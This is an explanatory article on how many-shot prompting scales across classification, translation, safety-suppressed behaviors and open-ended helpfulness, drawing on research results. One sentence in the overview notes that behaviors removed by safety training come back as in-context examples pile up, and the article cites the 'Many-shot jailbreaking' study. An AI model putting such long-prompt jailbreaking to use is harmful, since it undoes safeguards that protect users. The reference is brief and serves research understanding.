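# Why many-shot prompting scales for some behaviors but saturates for open-ended helpfulness

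## What is many-shot prompting, and what does it mean for it to scale or saturate?

Many-shot prompting adapts a large language model to a task by placing dozens to thousands of solved examples in its prompt. A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the prompt is the text it receives before answering. Each example, or "shot", pairs an input with its desired output, such as a bank customer's message and its category, or an English sentence and its German translation. A new input follows the last example, and the model continues the pattern by supplying an output. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change.

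In-context learning is the broader name for any change in a model's behavior caused by its prompt. The term comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), whose paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They gave the model an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction with one example (one-shot), or an instruction with as many examples as would fit (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes one from training.

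In 2020, GPT-3's context window, the amount of text it could take in at once, was 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 examples. *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples* (2023) reports early runs with up to 2,000 examples on very small models; for one of them, OPT-350M, a single example gave the best score on six of ten datasets. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) used a version of Llama-2-7B with an 80,000-token window and found that accuracy was still rising past 2,000 examples. In late 2026, the leading commercial models take about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million for each of the latest Claude models. The number of examples used in everyday practice has not grown to match, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still recommends "a few well-crafted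 examples".

How many examples fit in a context window depends on their length. Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, fitted 5,390 labeled bank messages into the 128,000-token window of Llama-3.1-8B. The same window holds little more than 200 of the pairs of requests and full written answers that Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*. A hundred examples can therefore mean very different amounts of text, and the experiments on written answers stop at example counts near the low end of the range in some classification experiments.

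The experiments also differ in the kind of model they start from. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as a web page might. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further to answer requests as an assistant. One form of this training is instruction fine-tuning, which updates the model's weights using pairs of requests and good answers. Zhao and colleagues gave their examples to base models to test whether a prompt could replace that training. Upasani and colleagues worked mainly with instruction-tuned models, which can be much more accurate. With 3,850 examples of bank messages in the prompt, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B chose the right category 80.8% of the time, compared with 33.9% for the base version.

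Many-shot prompting produces differently shaped curves on four kinds of task. In classification, where the model picks a label from a fixed list, Bertsch and colleagues found that going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average. In translation, the gain depends on the language pair; from English to German, Upasani and colleagues measured a gain of half a point on a 100-point scale between 4 and 32 examples. Behaviors that safety training had suppressed return as examples accumulate, along a curve regular enough that *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) describes it with a short formula. For open-ended helpfulness, meaning the quality of free-form answers to arbitrary requests, Zhao and colleagues found that gains stopped after roughly 10 to 30 examples. Much of this evidence comes from small open models with 7 or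 8 billion parameters that were current in 2023 and 2024.

### The measures

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's answer matches the reference answer. It suits tasks with one right answer and gives no credit for answers that are almost right. For translation, where several wordings are right, researchers often use BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences in the model's translation, usually of one to four words, also occur in a human reference translation. It also penalizes output that is too short. BLEU runs from 0 to 100, but a good translation worded differently from the reference scores far below 100.

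Negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer. The researcher chooses the answer in advance, so the model does not have to write one. A probability of 1 gives an NLL of 0, and less likely answers give higher values.

Free-form answers have no single reference to match, so experimenters usually have a second language model, called a judge, grade them. On MT-Bench, a test of 80 two-turn conversations, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compares the tested model's answers to 805 requests with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the score is the win rate, the share of comparisons the tested model wins. Zhao and colleagues used both benchmarks, and any bias in the judge's grading affects the scores on both.

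### How a measure shapes a curve

If extra examples raise the probability of the right answer from 0.001 to 0.01, NLL falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a third of the way to zero. Sampling 100 answers before and after the change would yield an average of 0.1 right answers before and 1 after, with about a one in three chance of no right answers in either sample. If the model always gives its most probable answer, the number of right answers stays at zero until the right answer becomes the most probable, and then jumps. On a question with two possible labels, raising the right label's probability from 0.45 to 0.55 turns a wrong answer into a right one, while NLL falls only from 0.80 to 0.60.

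The effect also appears in research on model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), smaller models' error rate stayed near 100% on three text-generation tasks while their cross-entropy loss (NLL averaged over the text) was already improving. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), as summarized in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), argued that many sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of a pass-or-fail measure.

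Some jumps, however, still appear when the measure changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports scores for partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, using accuracy and two continuous measures based on the probabilities the models assign to the answers. On all three measures, improvement began at the same tipping point. A flat stretch or a jump may therefore come from a pass-or-fail measure, but only scoring the same runs with a second measure can show whether it does.

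Those studies varied the amount of training, but Bertsch and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the number of examples. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, both strong models of 2024, between 50 and 3,000 examples from Clinic-150, a set of user requests with 151 labels. Accuracy leveled off early, but the number of answers outside the label set kept falling. They ran each setting only once, but the result shows that additional examples still changed the models' behavior after accuracy had leveled off.

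This matters when comparing the four tasks because researchers have plotted their curves in different units. A smooth curve for suppressed behaviors in NLL and a flat one for helpfulness in judge scores could differ partly because of how each was measured.

### The power law

When the measure is NLL, a formula with three parameters often describes the curve well:

NLL(n) = C·n^(−α) + K

In this formula, n is the number of examples. Arora and colleagues credit this power law to Anil and colleagues' *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). With one example the value is C + K, so C is how far the curve starts above its final level, K. The exponent α sets the speed of learning, and each doubling of n multiplies the part above K by 2^(−α). K is the part that no number of examples removes.

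Take C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 1, values chosen only for illustration:

| Examples | NLL | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 2.00 | 0.135 |
| 64 | 1.50 | 0.223 |
| 256 | 1.25 | 0.287 |
| 1,024 | 1.13 | 0.325 |

Every fourfold increase in examples halves the distance to K. With α = 0.25, halving it would take a sixteenfold increase. On ordinary axes, the curve looks nearly flat after the first hundred examples, though it follows the same law at 1,000 examples as at 10. A flat curve on these axes therefore doesn't show whether the model has reached K or is still approaching it slowly. Papers on scaling prefer logarithmic axes because the distance to K then forms a straight line of slope −α.

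The meaning of K depends on the task. A K above zero is a lasting shortfall when only one answer is right, but it can be harmless for an open-ended request. If a thousand different answers were equally good and a perfect model spread its probability evenly over them, each would have a probability of 0.001, and the NLL of any one of them would stay at about 6.9 no matter how many examples were added to the prompt.

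The formula gives no finite value at zero examples, though one variant fixes this by replacing n with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is another constant. With positive C and α, the curve can only fall, so it cannot describe tasks where more examples do harm. A good fit is also weak evidence about the mechanism. Arora and colleagues fitted the power law and three alternatives to seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average error was 0.168 for the power law and between 0.160 and 0.164 for the others, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The formula's parameters are best treated as a summary of the curve over the measured range.

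### Ceiling, plateau and decline

Many-shot prompting scales on a task when each further batch of examples, usually a doubling or a tenfold increase, keeps improving the result. It saturates when further examples stop improving the result, which can describe three different outcomes. Upasani and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from late 2024, on a range of tasks with up to 32 examples, and their results include a possible example of each outcome.

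On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose from 38.8% with no examples to 93.7% with 4, and was 93.5% with 32. The model was already close to the ceiling of 100%, and some of the remaining gap may be impossible to close if the answer key has mistakes. A flat line near the ceiling is almost no evidence of whether the model could learn more from the prompt, because a harder test might still show gains.

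English-to-German translation had a BLEU score of 34.5 without examples, 37.0 with 4, 37.4 with 16 and 37.5 with 32. This is close to a plateau, the range in which further examples no longer change the result beyond noise. Such a plateau needs an explanation because the score is far below the nominal maximum of 100, which on paper leaves room to improve. Identifying a plateau also requires testing enough examples. On Banking77, the set of bank messages, Upasani and colleagues place the plateau at 50 to 70 examples for each of the 77 categories, but the context window was full at 70 per category. In one comparison, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 82.3% over that range, while reshuffling the examples could by itself move results by 2 to 3%. The data therefore fit a slow rise cut short by the context window about as well as they fit a plateau.

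Decline means that added examples make the result worse. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, peaked at 51.9% with 4 examples and fell to 48.8% with 32. This three-point drop is weak evidence because GPQA has only a few hundred questions. *AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case. It tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Accuracy was 54.1% with 8 examples, 78.0% with 256, 76.8% with 512 and 66.7% with 1,024.

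Decline is far from universal. Bertsch and colleagues looked for it on their datasets and found that performance rose or flattened, with no significant drop at higher example counts. Differences between tasks may explain part of the disagreement. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) separates tasks a model can do well by finding the few most similar examples from tasks that require understanding all the examples together. The best models maintained their performance with up to 64,000 tokens of examples on the first kind, while many models dropped sharply at only 16,000 on the second.

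Whether more examples help also depends on the model. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, again found steady gains on classification, but adding more worked solutions to mathematics problems could lower the accuracy of even Llama 3.3 70B. Models trained to reason at length before answering did benefit from more worked solutions. Qwen3-14B, for example, solved 66.2% of geometry problems with 16 worked solutions in the prompt and 73.1% with 128.

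## Why does classification keep improving with hundreds or thousands of examples?

A few examples cannot cover a classification task with many labels. Each message in Banking77, a dataset of bank messages, has one of 77 intents, such as a failed top-up or a lost card, so a prompt with ten examples leaves at least 67 intents without one. If all 77 were equally common, it would take about 380 random draws on average to get at least one example of each. Under the same assumption, it would take about 15 draws for six labels and 845 for the 151 labels of Clinic-150. Until every label has an example, part of the gain from adding more comes from covering new labels.

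Label names make up for some of the missing examples, because a model can often infer what "lost or stolen card" covers. *Learning how to Forget* (2026), a study of training models for long prompts, replaces the names with numbers in its tests, so the model must infer each label's meaning from the examples alone.

Bertsch and colleagues saw accuracy rise past 2,000 examples, when nearly every label would have appeared several times, so unseen labels cannot explain the whole curve. Later examples can still help clarify the boundaries between labels. For example, Banking77 has separate labels for pending and failed top-ups, and a customer's message that money added an hour ago has not arrived could fit either. The right choice depends partly on how the people who labeled the data separated the two, which general knowledge of English does not reveal. Another labeled message of this kind can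 show which label they would choose. Larger label sets usually have more of these similar pairs. Six labels form 15 pairs and 77 form 2,926, although most of those are easy to tell apart.

The accuracy figures from Bertsch and colleagues broadly fit this account. They tested two versions of Llama-2-7B, the original with a context window of about 4,000 tokens and one with a window of 80,000, filling both windows with randomly chosen examples. TREC and TREC-fine contain questions sorted by the kind of answer they need, and NLU contains requests to a digital assistant. The third column is estimated from the average length of an example.

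| Dataset | Labels | Examples per label in 4,000 tokens | Best accuracy, 4,000 tokens | Best accuracy, 80,000 tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 30 | 82.3% | 90.0% | 7.7 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 3.5 | 61.4% | 77.2% | 15.8 |
| NLU | 68 | 2.9 | 76.9% | 87.5% | 10.6 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 1.9 | 56.4% | 88.1% | 31.7 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 1.2 | 60.9% | 89.3% | 28.4 |

In the cleanest comparison, TREC and TREC-fine use the same questions with coarse or fine labels, and the gain from the longer window is twice as large with the fine labels. However, the NLU results show that the number of labels does not exactly determine the gain, and the 80,000-token model also had extra training on long texts. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting advertisements for illegal goods and services, similarly found that the number of examples mattered much more for sorting the advertisements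 into several categories than for making a yes-or-no decision. The best models improved almost linearly as examples were added.

Examples also greatly improve fact extraction from documents, but a handful supplies most of the gain. Upasani and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct copy requested facts out of US Food and Drug Administration documents (the FDA dataset) and web pages (SWDE). On FDA, accuracy was 39.65% with no examples, 86.8% with 4 and 89.7% with 32, so the first four examples gave 94% of the gain. On SWDE, accuracy rose from 74.2% to 92.9% and then to 96.4% with the same numbers of examples. Each document already contains the answer, and the examples mainly have to show what to copy and in what form. The later examples still helped on SWDE, where the error rate halved between 4 and 32 examples.

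### Looking up the nearest examples

A model given a thousand labeled messages could work out a general rule for each label, or it could find the few messages most like the new one and copy their label. Bertsch and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by restricting attention, the operation through which a model draws information from earlier tokens. Normally, each example in a prompt can draw on all the examples before it. They divided the examples into blocks and let each example draw only on its own block, the previous two and the first one in the prompt. The question at the end could still draw on everything.

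On Banking77, letting each example attend only to others in its block of 50 was enough to recover 95% of the accuracy of full attention. With the block size fixed at about 10 examples or more, adding blocks raised accuracy steeply, even though the model encoded each example with no more context than before. These results suggest that the gains come mainly from having more examples to look up when the question arrives, and that encoding a large set of examples together adds little.

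The separation was incomplete, because with blocks of 50 an example could still draw on up to 199 others. Blocks of fewer than 10 gave accuracy near zero. Accuracy also fell by 25.7 points when Bertsch and colleagues sorted 1,169 examples from Clinic-150 by label, so that each example sat among others with the same label. An example seems to need a few neighbors with different labels for the model to encode it usefully.

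Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced such a lookup inside three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts paired sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. As the model reads an example, it stores both the label and the class of the preceding sentence at the label's position. About 90 attention heads then compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the matching labels. In one test, replacing the sentence in a single example with one from the other class, while keeping the label, cut the odds of the right answer about eighteenfold. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed the odds by only about 8%.

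They also found that each head's total attention to the matching examples stays roughly fixed, so additional matches divide that total among more positions. If large label sets work the same way, the tenth clear example of a class adds little, while the first example of a missing class adds a lot. Applying the finding to large label sets is an extrapolation, because the prompts had at most 12 examples and mostly two classes.

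Zou and colleagues devised a test for lookup that needs no access to a model's insides, and used it to build a benchmark called ManyICLBench. For each question they remove the 10% of examples that are least similar to it and record the score, P_least. They then put those back, remove the 10% that are most similar, and record P_most. Similarity here means shared words. The sample learning ratio averages the result over seven prompt lengths l, from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens:

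SLR = (1/7) · Σ P_least(l) / P_most(l)

A ratio well above 1 means that the score drops more when the similar examples are removed, as expected if the model relies on them. All the classification tasks that Zou and colleagues measured had high ratios, though the ratio for labeling the relation between people in a dialogue was only moderately high. Mathematics, summarization and most of the reasoning tasks had ratios close to 1. Removing similar examples might have lowered the score only because it removed the right label from the prompt, so Zou and colleagues also replaced them with dissimilar examples that had the same label. Classification still had the higher ratios, so the model was using the content of the similar examples as well as their labels.

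On the tasks with high ratios, the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 32.1 with 1,000 tokens of examples to 70.6 with 64,000, while on the others it stayed between 37 and 42. Zou and colleagues describe the second group as tasks that require learning from all the examples, but the ratio would also be near 1 if the model made little use of any of them. Their own check gives some support to the second explanation, because on some of these tasks new examples helped no more than repeated copies of old ones.

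Chung and colleagues found a similar split between tasks using a different method. For each question, they built one prompt from the most similar examples and another from the least similar, then averaged the results across five models, including two Qwen3 models from 2025. Similar examples gave better results than dissimilar ones on Banking77, but worse results on geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories. Two bank messages that resemble each other usually have the same intent, but two geometry problems that look alike may need different methods.

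### Similar examples or varied ones

If classification works largely by lookup, a short prompt with the right examples should be able to replace a long one. This works very well when there are few examples. On Banking77, Bertsch and colleagues compared random examples with those that BM25, a standard word-matching search, found for each message. Using the search raised the score by 51.5 points with one example, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. A long random prompt already contains close matches for most messages, so searching for them adds less. A fixed random prompt also takes less compute, because the model can process it once and reuse the stored result for every message.

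Upasani and colleagues found that selecting examples by similarity can reduce accuracy as more are added. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the one message from each intent that was most similar to the question, 77 examples in all, accuracy was 83.4%. With the 70 most similar messages from each intent, 5,390 in all, it fell to 67.4%. The same number of messages drawn at random from the whole dataset gave 82.3%, about the same as the 77 selected examples. The researchers attribute the drop to similar messages becoming redundant, while random selection keeps adding variety.

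Redundancy probably does not explain the whole 16-point drop. Banking77 has about 10,000 training messages, so a selection of 5,390 includes more than half of them, and the similar and random selections must have shared many messages. Upasani and colleagues also report that choosing 70 messages at random from each intent did worse than choosing the 70 most similar. Two random selections of the same size from the same dataset therefore scored about 15 points or more apart, though they differed only in whether each intent had an equal share. The order of the examples might explain this gap. If the prompts built intent by intent also listed the messages intent by intent, they would resemble the sorted prompts that did so badly in the tests of Bertsch and colleagues.

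*Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides better support for the case for variety. It tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash with up to 200 examples. On TREC with 50 labels, accuracy barely changed after the first 50 examples when they were similar to the query. With random examples, accuracy kept rising up to 200 but was still lower than with similar ones. On MetaTool, where the model decides which software tool a request needs, random examples helped, while similar ones were hardly better than none.

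Golchin and colleagues then combined the two, adding 20 similar examples for each question to a large fixed set chosen at random or for variety. The combination matched similarity selection on TREC and beat it on MetaTool and on ANLI, a three-label test of whether one sentence follows from another. With 200 examples, it needed about a tenth of the computation of similarity selection because only the 20 similar examples changed between questions. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) describes a method for choosing examples that together resemble the whole dataset. It looks for a set that would move a model's weights in the same average direction as training on all the data, and it also improved many-shot results.

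### Where classification levels off

Classification also saturates. Upasani and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct plateaus on Banking77 at 3,850 to 5,390 examples, but its accuracy there is well below what a model of that size can achieve. Bertsch and colleagues found that the 80,000-token version of Llama-2-7B, an older model, reached 88.1% on the dataset with random examples and 94.0% with examples found by search. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because Bertsch and colleagues allowed the model to produce only valid labels. Scoring may also explain why the base version of Llama-3.1-8B reached only 33.9% with 3,850 examples, since Llama-2-7B is also a base model and did far better when limited to valid labels.

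More labeled data would still have helped after the prompt was full. Bertsch and colleagues got the highest accuracy on most of their datasets by fine-tuning all the model's weights on many more examples than the context window could hold. On Clinic-150, however, fine-tuning never beat prompting with the same number of examples.

The length of the prompt can itself cause a plateau. On the lookup tasks in ManyICLBench, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 70.6 with 64,000 tokens of examples to 65.9 with 128,000. The effect varies by model. Over the same range in ManyICLBench, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct lost 13 points, while Qwen2-72B-Instruct lost almost nothing. In Upasani and colleagues' Banking77 results, the last two points on the curve correspond to about 91,000 and 128,000 tokens, so the benefit of more examples and the harm from a longer prompt may have roughly cancelled out. Upasani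 and colleagues also suggest a more general limit on learning from prompts, caused by how attention averages over redundant examples.

A model that starts with more relevant knowledge tends to level off sooner. On Banking77, the 70-billion-parameter Llama outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one at small and moderate numbers of examples, but the smaller model caught up as the number grew. The early plateau of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B on Clinic-150 fits this pattern. Strong models can work out what most everyday intents mean from their names, so the examples mainly help with unusual boundaries between intents.

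Image classification shows the effects of both label count and prior knowledge. Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro up to about 2,000 labeled images from each of ten datasets. On five of them, accuracy was still rising at the largest number of examples. Four of those five had between 10 and 47 classes, while the five datasets that peaked earlier all had fewer than 10. The exception was a set of retina photographs with only four classes. The model had much to learn about these classes, since it scored 25.8% without examples, about what guessing would give, and its best result with examples was 55.0%. But low starting accuracy does not guarantee that adding examples will keep helping. On a two-class test of whether a molecule binds to a target, Gemini started at 48.0% and never got beyond 55.5%. Some of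 the test sets had only 100 to 200 images, so the exact position of a peak is uncertain.

A handful of examples is often enough when the task is familiar and has only two or three labels. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five small instruction-tuned models on three datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used 0 to 15 examples. Llama-3.1-8B did best with a single example on all three datasets. Gemma 2, the largest of the five with 9 billion parameters, did best with 10 or 15, but its scores hardly changed with the number of examples. Phi-4-mini did need more examples on MNLI, which has three labels. With up to five, it gave nearly every question the same label, and with 15 it matched Gemma 2. The experiment cannot show whether hundreds of examples would have helped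 further.

On QNLI, one of the three datasets, Ou and colleagues saw Qwen2.5-7B improve up to 256 examples even though there are only two labels. Their scoring may account for much of that rise. They counted an answer as right only if its text matched the label exactly. Without examples, the model scored 20.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between the labels, so it was probably answering in the wrong form much of the time. Dikaios and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the two labels. With 8 examples, they measured 73.7% on QNLI for Llama-3.2-3B, while Ou and colleagues measured 51.7% for a Llama-3.2 model of the same size. Differences in the prompts or in the version of the model may contribute to this gap, but models could have been learning the form of the answer from many of the examples in the longer prompts.

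Published results for newer models mostly cover short prompts, and they are mixed. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) compares 0, 4 and 12 examples. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from late 2025, improved at each step, whereas Qwen3-8B did best with 4. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) tests five models with up to 8 examples and finds that the best number ranges from 0 to 8. Llama 3.3 70B's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.91 without examples, 0.64 with two and 0.78 with eight. The newest models with many-shot classification results appear to be from the first half of 2025, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, so it is unknown how much many-shot prompting would improve classification by the leading models of late 2026. Their accuracy would probably level off early on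 everyday intents, and later on labels that follow an organization's own conventions, which a model cannot work out from the label names.

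## Why does translation scale for some languages and barely move for others?

A translation is free text, like an answer to an open-ended request, but the gain from examples differs greatly between languages. Translation can therefore be used to test whether gains stop early just because the model has to write free text instead of choosing a label.

Gains level off early when both languages are well resourced. When Upasani and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on WMT16, a standard translation test from 2016, the first four examples produced 83% of its three-point BLEU gain from English to German. From German to English, the model scored 44.8 without examples, 46.3 with 4, 46.9 with 16 and 47.0 with 32. They class translation as open-ended generation and attribute the small gains to how well the model's training already covers the task. Because the model already knows both languages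 well, their translation experiment cannot show whether the gains are small because of that training or because the output is open-ended.

### Languages the model barely knows

Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, tested ten languages that are rare in training data. They gave four models up to 1,000 sentence pairs from FLORES+, a collection of translated Wikipedia text. Their main measure was chrF++, which counts how many short character sequences, words and word pairs a translation shares with a reference. Like BLEU, it runs from 0 to 100, but the two scales are not comparable. These are the scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash when translating from English with randomly chosen examples:

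| Target language | 0 examples | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamazight | 2.6 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Oro | 13.6 | 17.7 | 24.8 | 35.0 | 42.9 |
| Ladin | 38.9 | 39.4 | 45.5 | 49.3 | 53.9 |
| Anaang | 15.9 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 26.9 | 29.0 |
| Ibibio | 25.0 | 25.3 | 27.3 | 31.9 | 34.5 |
| Emakhuwa | 26.8 | 27.5 | 28.9 | 33.0 | 36.0 |
| Mauritian Creole | 55.4 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 | 60.8 |
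| Quechua | 33.4 | 34.1 | 35.2 | 36.7 | 38.8 |
| Efik | 31.3 | 31.7 | 32.2 | 34.4 | 35.6 |
| Sudanese Arabic | 43.9 | 44.8 | 45.5 | 46.1 | 47.5 |

Translation scores for Oro, a Nigerian language, rose 29 points, 18 of them after the tenth example, while scores for Sudanese Arabic rose less than 4. The model wrote free text in every case, so free text alone does not make gains stop early. But translation is a narrower task than open-ended help because the source sentence determines what the output has to mean.

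Oro's gains slowed from 2.4 points between 250 and 500 examples to 1.2 between 500 and 1,000. Lu and colleagues had only 1,012 sentence pairs, so it is unclear where the curve would have leveled off. Efik seems to have leveled off by 500 examples, and Sudanese Arabic barely moved between 25 and 500. Differences of half a point mean little here, because Gemini's scores differed by up to 0.5 between two nearly identical sets of 1,000 examples. One set was chosen at random and the other with BM25, the word-matching search, but they must have shared at least 988 pairs.

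The large gains in Oro have a precedent. According to Lu and colleagues, *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) found that translation into Bemba and Kurdish improved substantially when the prompt gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), Salim, Carlin and colleagues note that performance in that study did not always rise steadily as the prompt grew.

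Comparing the two directions of translation helps separate reading a language from writing it. From Ladin to English, Gemini scored 62.2 without examples and never exceeded 64.7 with them, while from English to Ladin it gained 15 points. Ladin is a Romance language, so Gemini could probably already read much of it because it resembles related languages, and needed the examples mainly to write it. Gemini scored only 34.5 from Efik to English without examples, and a thousand examples added only 3 or 4 points in either direction. A low starting score therefore does not guarantee a large gain, perhaps because a thousand sentences are too few to teach most of a language. Oro does not fit this explanation, because Gemini's starting score into English was even lower than for Efik, but it gained far more.

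Gains on the same language can also differ between models. Llama 3.3 70B, which gained little on German, improved from 36.5 to 47.8 on Mauritian Creole with 500 examples. Gemini started at 55.4 and gained 5 points. On Oro, both models started at about 14, but with 500 examples Gemini reached 41.7 and Llama only 28.8. The gain seems to depend on how much the model has left to learn and how well it learns from a prompt. With 1,000 examples, Llama's Oro score fell back to 25.6. Lu and colleagues attribute such failures in the two open models they tested to limited context windows and a weaker ability to use many examples.

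Salim and colleagues found an earlier plateau in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, both built for prompts of up to a million tokens. The average gain for Javanese and Sundanese was about 4 chrF++ points. Gains started to level off at 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples, probably between a few hundred and a thousand sentence pairs. Scores then fell as the prompt neared the context limit, in some runs to below the score without examples. These results may understate what good examples can do, because GPT-5 wrote the English side of the pairs and the sentences came from a different source than the test.

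### What the examples supply

A single example can supply some of what a model needs. The Tamazight references are in Tifinagh, an alphabet that is rare in training data. Without examples, Gemini wrote valid Tamazight in Latin letters, which matched almost nothing in the references. Before any examples, the odds of Tifinagh over Latin script were evidently low, but one example was enough to make Gemini switch. Gemini had already learned a good deal of the language, since it scored 44.0 from Tamazight to English with no examples. In Oro, by contrast, the first example added 4 points and the other 999 added 25.

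Vocabulary takes many more examples to supply. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, studied Kalamang, a recently documented language that models have not seen in training. They split a Kalamang grammar book into its translated sentences and words on one side and its explanations on the other, then gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash:

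| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang (chrF++) | Kalamang to English (chrF++) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated sentences and words only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Across all the prompts, the score rose linearly with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. The explanations added no significant benefit beyond the words they contained. The model may still have learned grammar from the translated sentences, which also show word order and endings. The test had only 100 sentences.

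Adding more of the grammar book does not always improve translation. *MiniMax-01* (2025) reports results for Qwen-Long on the same language, with the grammar book and 375 translation examples as context. Qwen-Long scored 16.6 with no context, 48.5 with half the book and 45.9 with all of it.

If vocabulary is the main shortage, the best examples should be those that contain the words the model needs. Aycock and colleagues tried this by retrieving five examples for each word of the sentence. The resulting prompt of about 800 tokens scored 38.9 for translation into Kalamang, while a prompt of about 15,600 tokens with all the book's translated sentences scored 26.6. For translation into Nepali, which Gemini already knew, the same method raised its score only from 42.5 to 43.2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which knew less Nepali, rose from 28.6 to 37.6. Lu and colleagues also found that 50 examples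 chosen by word matching did as well, on average, as 250 random ones.

Vocabulary could also explain why gains in a language like Oro continue for so long, even as they shrink. A few hundred examples can cover all 77 labels in Banking77, but a language has many thousands of words. Common words appear in the first few sentences, and each later batch mostly repeats them while adding a few rarer ones.

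Some results do not fit an explanation based on vocabulary alone. When Lu and colleagues added a dictionary to prompts with 25 examples, scores for translation into Efik and Anaang changed by about half a point at most, and 50 examples without the dictionary always scored higher. But the dictionaries were probably small and incomplete. In tests by Aycock and colleagues, a list of 3,813 Kalamang words raised Gemini's score from 11.0 to 29.1.

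Gains from examples that a model writes for itself are harder to explain with the vocabulary account. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write extra translation examples and added the better half, 1,500 of them, to the real ones. The model's scores on six languages rose by 1.4 to 3.0 points on chrF, a metric closely related to chrF++. A model cannot teach itself words it does not know, so these examples must have helped in some other way. German gained about as much as Bemba and Ewe, which suggests that even a well-resourced language can still improve a little.

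Baek and colleagues also tested how much models rely on the examples by replacing some of the translations with those of other sentences. Scores hardly changed when fewer than a quarter were wrong but fell beyond that, especially for languages such as Bemba and Ewe. Models probably depend more on the prompt when they know less of the language.

Even so, what a model already knows can matter more than anything the examples add. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, on all 1,012 English–Efik pairs and then put 250 of them in its prompt. It scored 30.1, while Gemini scored 31.3 with no examples. Prompting still used the data efficiently. Gemma scored 28.4 with 25 well-chosen examples and no fine-tuning, compared with 27.3 with fine-tuning and no examples.

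### What the scores can miss

Scores that compare a translation with a reference can miss improvements that a reader would notice. Upasani and colleagues report only BLEU for German, and later examples might have improved the style of the translations without changing that score. Salim and colleagues used both chrF++ and COMET-22, a model that predicts human ratings of translations, and both scores rose, plateaued and then fell. This is evidence against a large hidden improvement in their tests, but it comes from only two small models and two languages.

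In languages the model barely knows, the scores can instead exaggerate the improvement. Lu and colleagues asked a native speaker of Oro to rate Gemini's translations of one sentence from 0 to 100. The translations made with 1 and 10 examples both received 0, and the one made with 250 received 60. Yet the average chrF++ score had risen by 11 points with 10 examples. One sentence is very little evidence, but it suggests that some of the early gain came from text that looked like Oro but was useless as a translation.

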